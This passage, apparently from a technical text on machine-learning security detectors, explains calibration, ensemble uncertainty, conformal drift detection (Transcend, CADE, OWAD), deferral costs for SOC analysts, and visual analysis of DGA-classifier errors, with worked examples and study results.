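The more serious limit is that the fitted function describes only events like those used to fit it. Zhu, Ding and colleagues tested this on 5,000 Android apps in *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026). They held out each of four malware types in turn, trained a neural network on the others, and fitted the recalibration on 200 apps of the familiar types. The table gives averages over the four types and three training runs. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), so confident errors raise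 it the most.

| | ECE, familiar types | Log loss, familiar types | Log loss, held-out type | Accuracy, held-out type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.101 | 0.503 | 0.763 | 57.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.099 | 0.503 | 0.789 | 57.7% |
| Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.457 | 0.815 | 48.5% |

Platt scaling did much better than no recalibration on familiar malware but worse on unfamiliar malware. Part of the worse result may come from the different shares of malware, which made up 75% of the apps used for fitting but 50% of those in the held-out test. The detector was also barely better than chance on the held-out types, each of which contained only one malware family. Platt scaling might do less harm with a stronger detector.

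Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate recalibration that accounted for each app's structure. One version had a slightly lower ECE than another on the held-out types, but it made about 43 errors with at least 90% confidence per 400 apps, compared with 32 for the other. They recommend checking measures such as log loss as well as ECE whenever probabilities decide what gets reviewed.

### Comparing the verdicts of several networks

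A deep ensemble indicates whether a different training run would have produced the same score, which a single network cannot do. The modeler trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then averages their scores. The networks should agree on cases where the training data make the answer clear, but they can differ more on cases with few similar training examples.

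Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units or weights at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Modelers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same file through the network many times, with a different random selection each time. The average of the results is the score, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. Li and colleagues used ten passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of uncertainty estimates in two-class models, used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

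### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For a probability p of malice it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. With M networks (or M dropout passes) that give the scores p₁ to p_M, and with p̄ as their average, the total splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

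model uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(p_m)

Data uncertainty is the average indecision of the individual networks, and model uncertainty is the extra indecision that comes from their disagreement. Yumlembam and colleagues call the three quantities entropy of expected, expected entropy and knowledge uncertainty. Consider three files and an ensemble of four networks:

| File | Scores | Average | Total | Data | Model |
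|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Files A and B have the same average score but need different remedies. Every network gives A an ambiguous score, so the modeler might look for a new feature, such as the asset list that identified the company's own vulnerability scanner. The networks give B conflicting scores, so labelling similar files and retraining should help.

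File C looks safe to judge, but the formulas can't guarantee it. A model uncertainty of zero means only that the four networks agree, and because they were trained on the same files, they may all be confidently wrong in the same way.

A scatter plot with data uncertainty on one axis and model uncertainty on the other separates files like A from files like B. Colouring the wrong verdicts shows which kind of uncertainty accompanies the errors, if either does. Li and colleagues plotted a histogram of total entropy and a curve of accuracy on the apps left after removing those above a given entropy. If entropy is informative, accuracy should rise as the cut-off falls. They also plotted entropy against two measures of disagreement for 2,000 apps and found all three closely related, so splitting the entropy may add little for some detectors. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research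 projects, lists a demonstrator from the SAPPAN project for visualising uncertainty from machine learning and data anonymisation.

### Results on security data

On familiar data, a plain recalibrated score can work better than the entropy measures. In the EMBER test, Yumlembam and colleagues applied a threshold to the recalibrated average score and accepted 281,026 correct verdicts and 96 wrong ones. None of the recalibrated ensemble's entropy measures accepted fewer than 233 wrong verdicts or more than 270,107 correct ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the average score included the decision-tree model, while the entropy measures used only the neural networks.

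The order changed when they trained on EMBER and tested on the packed programs in UCSB, where the reported detection rate fell to 71%. They put each measure into a conformal test, which checks how unusual a new input is compared with past ones. The rate of incorrect acceptances was 22.8% with probability as the measure and 16% with ensemble uncertainty. This is a real improvement, but the test still accepted many wrong verdicts.

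Ensembles can also improve detection. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) tested ensemble and Bayesian models on an industry-scale dataset from Sophos. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the best of them detected 80% of malware, compared with 69% for earlier methods.

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 24 systems that combined four Android detectors with six ways of producing probabilities. They trained the systems on Drebin and tested them on other Drebin apps, then on apps from VirusShare, a different collection. The table shows the results for DeepDrebin. Variational inference, the last method in the table, learns a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of a single value.

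| Method | Accuracy, Drebin | ECE, Drebin | Accuracy, VirusShare | ECE, VirusShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.006 | 64.0% | 0.359 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.3% | 0.007 | 64.0% | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.4% | 0.005 | 61.8% | 0.394 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.3% | 0.002 | 74.4% | 0.274 |
| Variational inference | 98.9% | 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.210 |

Variational inference had the worst calibration on familiar apps and the best on unfamiliar ones, so a SOC relying on the Drebin results alone would have made the wrong choice. Variational inference did less well with some of the other detectors, and the plain ensemble, which did badly with this detector, improved the calibration of the other three. Some of the rise in ECE also comes from the mix of apps, because 97% of the VirusShare apps were malware. The histograms are still worrying because, without recalibration, the detectors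 gave many VirusShare apps an entropy of zero, although even the most accurate detector was wrong on almost a third of the collection.

The scores are no better when detectors are tested on apps newer than their training data. When Li and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the following two years, accuracy declined, but most systems still gave most apps a low entropy, which indicates high confidence. Herzog and colleagues tested 16 confidence scores over 30 months of newer Android apps, up to December 2024, retraining the detectors every month with 400 new labels. Depending on the score, the 400 least certain verdicts each month included between 17.2% and 30.6% of that month's errors, compared with an average of 11.7% for 400 apps chosen at random. Even with the best score, an analyst who reviewed only those uncertain cases would have missed more than two-thirds of the errors.

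Herzog and colleagues also found that the detector with the highest F1 did not have the confidence scores that best predicted errors. Among the 1% of apps it was most confident about, it got 13% wrong, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% across all apps. On an older dataset, one detector's F1 rose from month to month while its confidence became worse than chance at separating errors from correct verdicts. The main comparison did not include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

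The uncertainty estimates failed completely on some apps modified to evade detection. Li and colleagues altered 1,100 malicious apps to get past a copy of DeepDrebin they had trained, then tested the 24 systems on them. In the stronger of two attacks, all six versions of DeepDrebin missed every app. The ECE was 1.000 for five versions and 0.992 for the one with temperature scaling, so they gave these malicious apps almost no chance of being malicious. DeepDroid, which reads an app's sequence of instructions instead of the features under attack, still caught at least 84% of them.

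## Finding inputs the detector has not learned to judge

Calibration holds only for inputs like those used to check it. To tell whether a new input is like them, the modeler has to compare it with past examples. If the match is poor, the system can defer the input, which means withholding the detector's verdict and passing the input to a person.

### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, or in what distinguishes malicious inputs from benign ones. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of change. The features of the inputs can change, for example when software companies adopt a new compression tool. The share of malicious inputs can change, as it does during a phishing campaign. Or the same features can come to mean something different, as when a new malware family matches harmless software in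 every feature the detector reads. Strictly, only this change of meaning is concept drift, but security researchers use the term for all three because it is hard to tell how many errors each causes.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get an extreme score

A simple detector could count the suspicious system calls in a program, n, and output the score σ(0.5 × (n − 10)). If the programs in its training data had between 0 and 20 such calls, a new backup tool with 60 would be far outside that range. It would still score almost 1, higher than the 0.993 for a program with 20 calls. The score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes, and an input can lie far from the boundary because it is unlike everything in the training data.

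Models that sort malware into families have a related problem. Their probabilities must add up to 1 across the known families, so a file from a new family must get a substantial probability for at least one wrong family. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (2019), Jordaney left a Windows malware family called Tracur out of the training data. The model gave some Tracur files a probability above 0.5 of belonging to another family. When Jordaney instead measured how well each Tracur file fitted each family separately, the values were all close to zero.

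### Conformal evaluation step by step

That separate measurement is conformal evaluation, the basis of the drift detector that Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced. For a detector with two classes, it works as follows:

1. The modeler chooses a nonconformity measure, a number that rises as an input looks less like a given class. It could be the distance from the average malware file or, for a model made of many decision trees, the share of trees that vote against the class.
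2. The modeler sets aside labelled inputs as a calibration set and calculates how strange each one is for its own class.
3. For a new input, the system calculates a p-value for each class. This is the share of calibration examples in that class that are at least as strange as the new input:

   p = (number of calibration examples at least as strange + 1) / (number of calibration examples + 1)

4. Credibility is the p-value of the class that the detector chose. Confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the other classes.
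5. If the credibility is below the threshold for the chosen class, the system defers the input.

Suppose there are 99 calibration files in each class and the detector calls a new file malware. Only 2 of the 99 malware files are at least as strange for malware as the new file, so its p-value for malware is (2 + 1) / 100 = 0.03. None of the benign files is as strange for the benign class, so the p-value there is (0 + 1) / 100 = 0.01. The confidence is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and the credibility is 0.03. The high confidence means only that the benign class fits badly. The low credibility shows that malware fits badly too. (Barbero and colleagues leave out the added 1s, which would make the p-values 0.02 and 0.)

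| New file | p, malware | p, benign | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical malware | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Resembles both classes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Resembles neither class | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The file that resembles both classes is a case of data uncertainty, and the one that resembles neither is a case of model uncertainty.

Even without drift, a credibility threshold defers some familiar inputs. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of malware just like the calibration malware will score below it by chance.

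The result also depends heavily on the nonconformity measure. For a linear detector such as Drebin, Barbero and colleagues count a file as stranger the closer it is to the decision boundary. By that measure, the backup tool with 60 suspicious calls would be the least strange "malware" of all, with a credibility of 1. Measuring distance from the average malware file would show that it is unusual. Before relying on a measure, the modeler can plot the p-values of correct and incorrect verdicts side by side for each class, which Barbero and colleagues call an alpha assessment. If the two distributions overlap heavily, no threshold will separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

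### Transcend and Transcendent

Transcend sets a separate threshold for each class. The team chooses either the performance it wants on the verdicts it keeps or the share of inputs it is willing to investigate, and the program searches for thresholds that optimize the other. In Jordaney's main Android test, the detector was trained on the Drebin collection and then scored apps from Marvin, a slightly newer one. The thresholds picked out 2,386 malicious and 241 benign apps for deferral.

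Joining two collections, Drebin and Marvin, probably made the drift too easy to find. Barbero and colleagues measured how far the malware's features had moved between training and test using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 697 for the Drebin and Marvin data but averaged 190 for apps that they drew from a single source over several years. The original method was also slow because it retrained the detector once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

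Their replacement, Transcendent, offers faster versions. The inductive version trains one detector and sets aside some data for calibration, and it took 11.5 processor hours. The cross-conformal version took about 36 hours. It splits the data into ten parts, trains ten detectors that each use a different part for calibration, and accepts a verdict if most of the detectors accept it.

Barbero and colleagues tested these on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014, then tested on each month of the next four years. They set the thresholds to defer less than 15% of the calibration apps. The table gives the area under time for F1, which is the average F1 over the test months.

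| Verdicts included | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Kept by credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Kept by credibility and confidence | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Kept by the detector's own probability | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Credibility worked much better than the detector's probability. The inductive version kept its F1 above 0.8 for two years, while the detector without deferral became worse than chance in less than a year. On a collection of PDF files with little drift, the probability did much better, though still not as well as credibility.

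In the inductive version, the detector had an F1 of 0 on the deferred apps, which means it missed all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misjudged every deferred app, but the score doesn't support this because F1 ignores benign apps correctly classified as benign. It therefore doesn't show how many benign apps the system deferred unnecessarily. Many of the deferred apps must have been benign, because only about 10% of all the apps were malware and the deferral rate started near 15% and rose.

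Two later studies, both from 2025, are less encouraging. Even the best confidence score tested by Herzog and colleagues missed most of the errors, though their monthly retraining may have removed the obvious drift and left the harder cases. The conformal test by Yumlembam and colleagues accepted many wrong verdicts on packed programs.

### CADE: measuring and explaining the distance

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, argue that simple distances stop being informative when files have thousands of features. CADE therefore learns a distance from the labels. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from them. For the Android data it compressed 1,340 features into 7 numbers. Training also adds a penalty for each pair of files, where d is the distance between their compressed versions and m is a fixed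 margin:

same family: d²

different families: max(0, m − d)²

This pulls files of the same family together and pushes different families at least m apart. CADE then calculates how unusual a new file's distance from the centre of each family is:

A = |distance − median distance in the family| / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the distances within a family typically vary. If the median distance is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2, a new file at a distance of 2.0 gets A = 5, which is above CADE's limit of 3.5. In a looser family with the same median but a MAD of 0.5, the same distance would give A = 2, and the file would count as a member. CADE flags a file as drifting only if its A exceeds the limit for every family.

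To test this, Yang, Guo and colleagues held out one malware family or attack at a time and measured how well each method found it among familiar inputs. The F1 scores in the table therefore measure how well each method finds unfamiliar inputs, not how well it detects malware.

| Test | CADE | Transcend | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,317 Android malware files, eight families | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
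| 130,702 network flows, three attacks and benign traffic | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Transcend's result on the network data varied so much between the three attacks (a standard deviation of 0.46) that its average means little. Barbero and colleagues object that the CADE study used an arbitrary nonconformity measure for Transcend and left out its thresholds, so the comparison may understate Transcend's performance.

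CADE also did well on malware from a security company, Blue Hexagon. When it was trained on 10 families and encountered 160 new ones the following month, its F1 was 0.95. With 15 known families, its F1 fell to 0.87, compared with 0.76 for Transcend. Most of the false positives were new variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway. More seriously, the Android and Blue Hexagon tests contained only malware, so they don't measure how often CADE would flag harmless new software.

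CADE can also reduce the number of labels needed for retraining. A detector trained on Drebin had an F1 of 0.70 on Marvin. Retraining it with the 100 Marvin apps that CADE ranked most useful to label raised its F1 to 0.91, while retraining it with 100 apps chosen by Transcend raised its F1 only to 0.71. This test used the same two collections that exaggerated the drift in the Transcend study.

To explain why a file drifts, CADE takes the most typical file in the nearest family and copies some of its feature values into the drifting file. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement brings the drifting file closest to the family's centre. In one case, CADE compared a file from FakeDoc, a family held out of training, with GingerMaster, the nearest known family. It selected 42 features, of which 27 were present in the file. Many of those 27 concerned reading and sending text messages,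 which agrees with outside reports that FakeDoc signs victims up to premium text services.

For FakeDoc as a whole, replacing the selected features cut the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07, and 98% of the files then counted as members of the known family. For a network attack, the same procedure cut the distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the flows crossed the limit. The Android explanations also contained 45 features on average, which is a lot for an analyst to read.

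CADE's autoencoder is separate from the detector it monitors, so it can flag a change in features that the detector hardly uses, or miss a small change that reverses the detector's verdict.

### OWAD: when normal behaviour changes

An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity, so its training data goes out of date when new software, devices or working habits change that activity, not when new attacks appear. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a tool that finds and corrects for such shifts. OWAD looks for a change across a whole batch of the detector's scores, whereas Transcend and CADE check inputs one at a time.

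OWAD first converts each score into a rank among past normal scores. In a detector whose scores rise as activity becomes more normal, a converted score of 0.8 means that 80% of past normal records scored lower. If nothing has changed, new records should spread evenly, with about 10% in each of ten equal bins. Suppose that 30% of this month's records land in the lowest bin and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. OWAD measures the difference between the new shares P and the old shares Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

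D = Σ P × log(P / Q)

The difference is about 0.15 with natural logarithms. OWAD tests whether chance could explain it by repeatedly shuffling the old and new records together, splitting them into two groups, and checking how often the difference between the groups is at least as large.

A shift in the scores could mean that normal behaviour has changed or that an attack is under way, and only a person can tell which. OWAD therefore searches for a small set of new records that, combined with old ones, reproduces the new distribution. Analysts label this set and remove any attacks. OWAD then updates the detector, penalising changes to the parts of the model that matter most for old behaviour that is still normal.

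Han and colleagues tested OWAD on honeypot traffic from Kyoto University collected between 2006 and 2015, 214 days of supercomputer logs, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared it with leaving the detector unchanged, ordinary retraining, an earlier updating method called UNLEARN, and adapted versions of CADE and Transcendent. They report that OWAD adapted better with fewer labels, and they also ran an initial deployment on logs from an electric power control system. The adapted versions were at some disadvantage because CADE and Transcendent were designed for detectors trained on both classes. OWAD can't replace a check on individual inputs, since one stolen account will hardly change the distribution of a month's logins.

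### Plots for following drift

A modeler can track credibility with monthly box plots for each class the detector predicts, drawn side by side with a line at the deferral threshold. If credibility falls toward the line for malware verdicts but stays steady for benign ones, the malware has probably changed. If it falls for benign verdicts in the week that the company installs new software, the software is the first thing to check. The plot requires no new labels, but labeling a sample of the low-credibility cases will show whether the verdicts were wrong. In Barbero and colleagues' data, the share of harmless apps deferred was fairly stable, and they attribute most of the detector's decline to changes in malware.

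Plotting the deferral rate over time can give an earlier warning of drift than plotting errors. In *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, Lu, Lu and colleagues point out that error rates can stay constant in the early stages of drift, so they track the model's uncertainty instead. Their work concerns machine learning in general and doesn't show how much warning a SOC would get. In Barbero and colleagues' test on Windows programs, the deferral rate jumped in the sixth month, when a large amount of unfamiliar malware arrived. The modeler should mark every retraining and threshold change on the plot, because both can change the deferral rate without any drift.

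The third plot shows the error rate of the remaining verdicts against the share of inputs kept. Suppose a detector makes 300 errors in 10,000 verdicts, and the system defers the verdicts with the lowest credibility.

| Deferred | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 150 | 150 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 1.1% |

The first 500 reviews find one error for every 3.3 inputs, and the next 500 find one for every 10. If the system deferred inputs at random, the error rate would stay at about 3%, so a flat curve means that credibility is no better than chance at picking out errors. Missed attacks and false alarms need separate curves because a combined curve would hide missed attacks, as a single accuracy figure does.

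### The cost of deferral

Suppose a detector gives 50,000 verdicts a day and the system defers 2% of them to analysts. At five minutes each, those 1,000 inputs take about 83 hours to review. That is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day, and many SOCs have fewer than ten people in total.

Starting from the time available is more practical. Two analysts with four hours each can review 96 inputs, or 0.19% of the day's verdicts. Barbero and colleagues use an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company can label 80 files a day. Their 15% deferral limit was well within that capacity because it amounted to only about 20 apps a day in their dataset. For the SOC with 50,000 verdicts, 15% would be 7,500 inputs and 625 hours of work. Transcendent's best results therefore apply more to a malware laboratory with a modest stream of files than to a busy SOC. When Barbero and colleagues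 instead minimized deferrals while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data, the deferral rate stayed below 10%, but the F1 of the kept verdicts declined during the test.

Grouping similar inputs saves more time than reviewing them faster. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest clustering the drifting files and inspecting a few from each cluster. If the 1,000 deferred inputs fell into 50 groups and one example were enough for each, the review would take just over four hours. A sandbox or a second detector could also handle some of the deferred inputs. The SOC still has to decide what happens while an input waits. Blocking every deferred file interrupts legitimate work, but letting them all run gives any malware among them time to act before it is reviewed.

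The analyst's answer may be uncertain as well. *Visual analytics for collaborative human-machine confidence in human-centric active learning tasks* (Legg, Smith and Downing, 2019) describes an interactive tool for active learning, in which a model starts with a small set of labelled examples and requests labels for more. The model outputs its confidence in each prediction, and the person can attach a confidence to each label, which the model takes into account when it learns. Legg and colleagues compared letting the model choose the examples, letting the person choose, and having them choose together. They found that stated confidence can make the model more robust to wrong labels that people give when they are tired or unsure.

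This tool would suit the review of deferred inputs, where a tired analyst's guess might otherwise become training data. But Legg and colleagues present it as a general tool, and they mention no security data in their summary of the experiments. A SOC would have to test whether analysts' stated confidence predicts which of their labels are correct.

### Familiar attacks and harmless novelty

Attackers who behave like ordinary users can pass all these checks. A login with a stolen password, at the usual hour and from the usual city, resembles thousands of normal logins and may have high credibility as a benign event. The same is true of malware that matches harmless software in every feature the detector uses. Changing the threshold won't help much in either case, because the system would also have to defer the ordinary logins and programs that resemble the attacks. The detector needs another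 source of information, such as what the account did after logging in.

An attacker can also make a malicious file look familiar by altering it until it resembles the benign calibration files. Yang, Guo and colleagues left attacks on CADE to future work. CADE also relies on correct training labels, so malware mislabelled as benign could make similar malware look like familiar, harmless software.

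Most new things in a company are harmless, so analysts who review unfamiliar inputs will mostly see harmless ones. If 0.1% of the 50,000 daily verdicts concern malicious inputs, that is 50 a day. Even if the system deferred all 50, the other 95% of the 1,000 deferred inputs would be benign, such as a software update, a new printer or an employee on a business trip. Retraining on the analysts' reviews can stop the system from deferring the same update next month, provided they labelled it correctly.

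## Grouping errors and seeing how the model arranges them

Some errors occur on familiar inputs that the detector scores confidently, so neither calibration nor deferral will catch them. To fix them, the modeler has to find groups of errors with a common cause.

The quickest way to find such groups is to split the errors by a recorded property such as file type, as the AI Total dashboard does. This misses any group whose common property nobody recorded. To find those, the modeler can look for inputs that produce similar values inside the model.

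### Confusion matrices with many classes

A confusion matrix counts verdicts by true class and predicted class. With only malicious and benign inputs it has four cells, but many detectors also name the malware family, and each family adds a row and a column. Here is an invented example with three families:

| True family | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000 files) | 960 | 30 | 10 |
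| B (1,000 files) | 20 | 975 | 5 |
| C (20 files) | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The detector labels 95.8% of the files correctly but gets every file from family C wrong. In the raw counts, the 30 A files labelled B look like a bigger problem than the 20 C files labelled B. Dividing each count by its row total shows that 3% of A files and 100% of C files were labelled B. The raw counts are still worth showing, because a 50% error rate could mean one mistake in a family of two files.

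Real differences between classes can be almost as large. In *RawMal-TF* (2025), models that sort malware by type correctly labelled, on average, 99.5% of the phishing files but only 49% of the worms. Only 51% of the files they labelled "autorun" were of that type. The full confusion matrix is needed to see which labels the misclassified worms received.

*AsmRAG* (2026) tests a system that identifies malware by retrieving similar machine code. The system had an F1 of 95% across 17 families. In the confusion matrix, its main errors were between Sality and Virtob, which share some of their code history, and between Muce and Parite, which infect files in nearly identical ways. The paper calls these confusions defensible. That seems fair, but the explanation came after the errors, and it would be more convincing if other families with shared code were also confused more often than unrelated ones.

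### Domain generation algorithms

Domain names are a harder case because people can't easily see what distinguishes the classes. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is code inside malware that produces a long list of domain names, for instance from the current date. The malware looks up every name on the list. Its operator can run the same code to find the names, register a few in advance, and send instructions through them. Defenders can cut off simpler malware by blocking the one fixed address it uses, but a DGA may produce thousands of new names every day.

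In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) gathered more than 149 million distinct domain names from 148 DGA families active between 2017 and 2025. Some names, such as jozzdd2jhftgiht, look random to a person, while others, such as osizi-deguq, could pass for words in an unfamiliar language.

A two-class detector predicts only whether a DGA produced a domain name. A multi-class detector also identifies the DGA, which helps the SOC work out what malware is on the machine and how to remove it. *Interpretable Visualizations of Deep Neural Networks for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection* (Becker, Drichel and colleagues, 2020) presents a visual tool for developers of multi-class detectors and applies it to two neural networks whose only input is the domain name. The data contained about 540,000 distinct names in 92 classes, with benign names from the central name server of RWTH Aachen University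 and the rest from DGArchive, a research collection of DGA output.

### A row of histograms for each class

A confusion matrix for 92 classes has 8,464 cells, which is too many to read comfortably. Becker and colleagues use a matrix of histograms instead, with one row per class and three columns. The first column shows how many of the class's names the model assigned to each of the 92 classes. The other two show the lengths of the names and the characters they use. The colour of each bar shows its size relative to the largest bar in that column, so small classes are easy to recognise.

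In the row for a DGA called chir, the first column has a single bar because the convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring characters, assigned every chir name to another DGA, chinad. The rest of the display shows that chir names are about as long as chinad names but use a smaller set of characters, and that there are far fewer chir names. These differences and the similar length may help explain the error.

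Each histogram shows one property, so it can hide classes that differ only in a combination of properties. The modeler can select rows, or filter names by length or spelling, and pass the selection to a second view.

### Five steps for each layer

The second view shows how the network arranges the selected names internally. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer contains nodes that output numbers called activations. At every layer, a name therefore has a list of activations, and names with similar lists are ones that the layer hardly distinguishes. The tool goes through the following steps for each layer:

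1. It calculates the activations for every selected name.
2. It shortens the lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original numbers with fewer combinations of them that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. It groups the shortened lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves isolated points unassigned.
4. It reduces the shortened lists to two dimensions with UMAP, a projection method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and draws the result as a scatter plot.
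5. It trains a decision tree to predict each name's cluster from readable features, such as the length, the top-level domain (the ending, such as .eu) and the longest run of consonants.

The scatter plot colours each name by cluster, marks wrong verdicts with triangles and outlines each class with contours. The tool clusters the names before projecting them, so UMAP can't create a false cluster, though it can make a real one look larger or more isolated than it is.

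The tree turns each cluster into a rule. Suppose a cluster contains 200 names, and the rule "at least ten characters and no digits" selects 220 names, 190 of which belong to the cluster. The rule covers 95% of the cluster, and 86% of the names it selects belong to the cluster. This is a good description, but others may be equally good, such as a rule based on the ending if nearly all the names in the cluster and few outside it end in .eu. The tree can use only the features it was given. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the tree offers only a possible explanation of the clusters, and the model may separate the names in some other way.

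### What the tool revealed about the two networks

In the first layer of the convolutional network, more than half of the chir and chinad names did not belong to any cluster, and the two classes overlapped heavily. In several later layers, the misclassified chir names formed clearly separated clusters, although these still included some chinad names. But the final layer assigned all the chir names to chinad. The network seems to extract information that would help separate the two classes but not use it in the final layer.

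Becker and colleagues suspect that class imbalance causes the error. They believe the final layer favours chinad because chinad has many more examples, while the intermediate layers learn useful features from all the classes. But their other model, a recurrent network that reads the name as a sequence, had no trouble separating chir from chinad after training on the same data. Imbalance alone therefore can't explain the error, though it may have combined with some weakness of the convolutional design. A modeler could test whether imbalance contributes by retraining the convolutional network with equal weight on the two classes.

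The tool also revealed a possible weakness in both networks. Names with at least two hyphens came only from the benign class and two DGAs, matsnu and tsifiri. Both networks separated these classes quickly, but in many layers the tree could pick out most of the benign names using only their length and longest run of consonants. An attacker might be able to evade the detector by generating names that match benign ones in both. Becker and colleagues left testing this to future work.

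They also used the tool to study what each layer of the convolutional network does. When all the selected names had the same top-level domain, the first convolutional layer always produced two clusters, which the tree separated mainly by length. When the names had similar lengths, the layer produced two or three clusters, which the tree separated mainly by top-level domain. For later layers, the trees used more complex features, such as runs of consonants or digits. The first layer therefore seems to respond mostly to length and top-level domain, which makes sense because many DGAs use only a few of each.

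All these results are preliminary. Becker and colleagues ran the tool themselves on subsets they had chosen to demonstrate its advantages, and left a user study to future work. They also warn that the clusters can change when the selection contains many classes, which could mislead a modeler who looks at only one selection.

### What a projection can falsely suggest

UMAP and an older method, t-SNE, are the most common ways to draw such scatter plots. Both are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and they preserve larger distances poorly. A large, loose cluster in the plot may therefore be no more varied in the original data than a small, tight one, and two clusters that are far apart may be as similar as two that nearly touch.

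Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show mathematically why gaps can mislead. t-SNE first converts the distances between points into probabilities that one point is a neighbour of another:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between points i and j, σ_i sets the width of the neighbourhood around point i, and the sum covers every point k other than i. t-SNE then arranges the points in the plot so that probabilities calculated in a similar way from the plot match these as closely as possible. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies every exponential by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same and t-SNE can produce the same plot.

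If the squared distance between two points is 1 when they belong to the same group and 4 when they belong to different groups, the distances are 1 and 2, and the groups are clearly separated. Adding 99 to these squared distances changes the distances to 10 and about 10.15. Each point is now almost as far from members of its own group as from members of the other, but t-SNE can still draw the groups with the same wide gap. Bergam and colleagues used this method to build an "impostor" dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets.

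Real gaps can also disappear from a plot. Adding a single point at the centre of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions destroyed a t-SNE plot that had shown two clear clusters. A detector may therefore separate two malware families even if they look mixed together in a plot.

Researchers often use these plots for unsuitable tasks. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. It rates both methods as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, cluster density or the separation between known classes. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their projection method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters in plots that don't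 preserve them. Jeon and colleagues count any use of a method for an unsuitable task as misuse, so their review can't show how many papers reached a wrong conclusion.

Their warning about class separation matters most for detectors, because modelers often use projections to see how well a classifier separates its classes. Given that warning, the UMAP plot is poor evidence of how clearly a layer separates chir from chinad. The HDBSCAN clusters are better evidence because they don't depend on the plot.

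The two studies seem to disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for finding them. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. The results are compatible if t-SNE makes some outliers easy to spot but hides others. A SOC looking for rare attacks therefore shouldn't be reassured by an ordinary-looking t-SNE plot, because the plot may hide them.

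### Using a plot to find groups of errors

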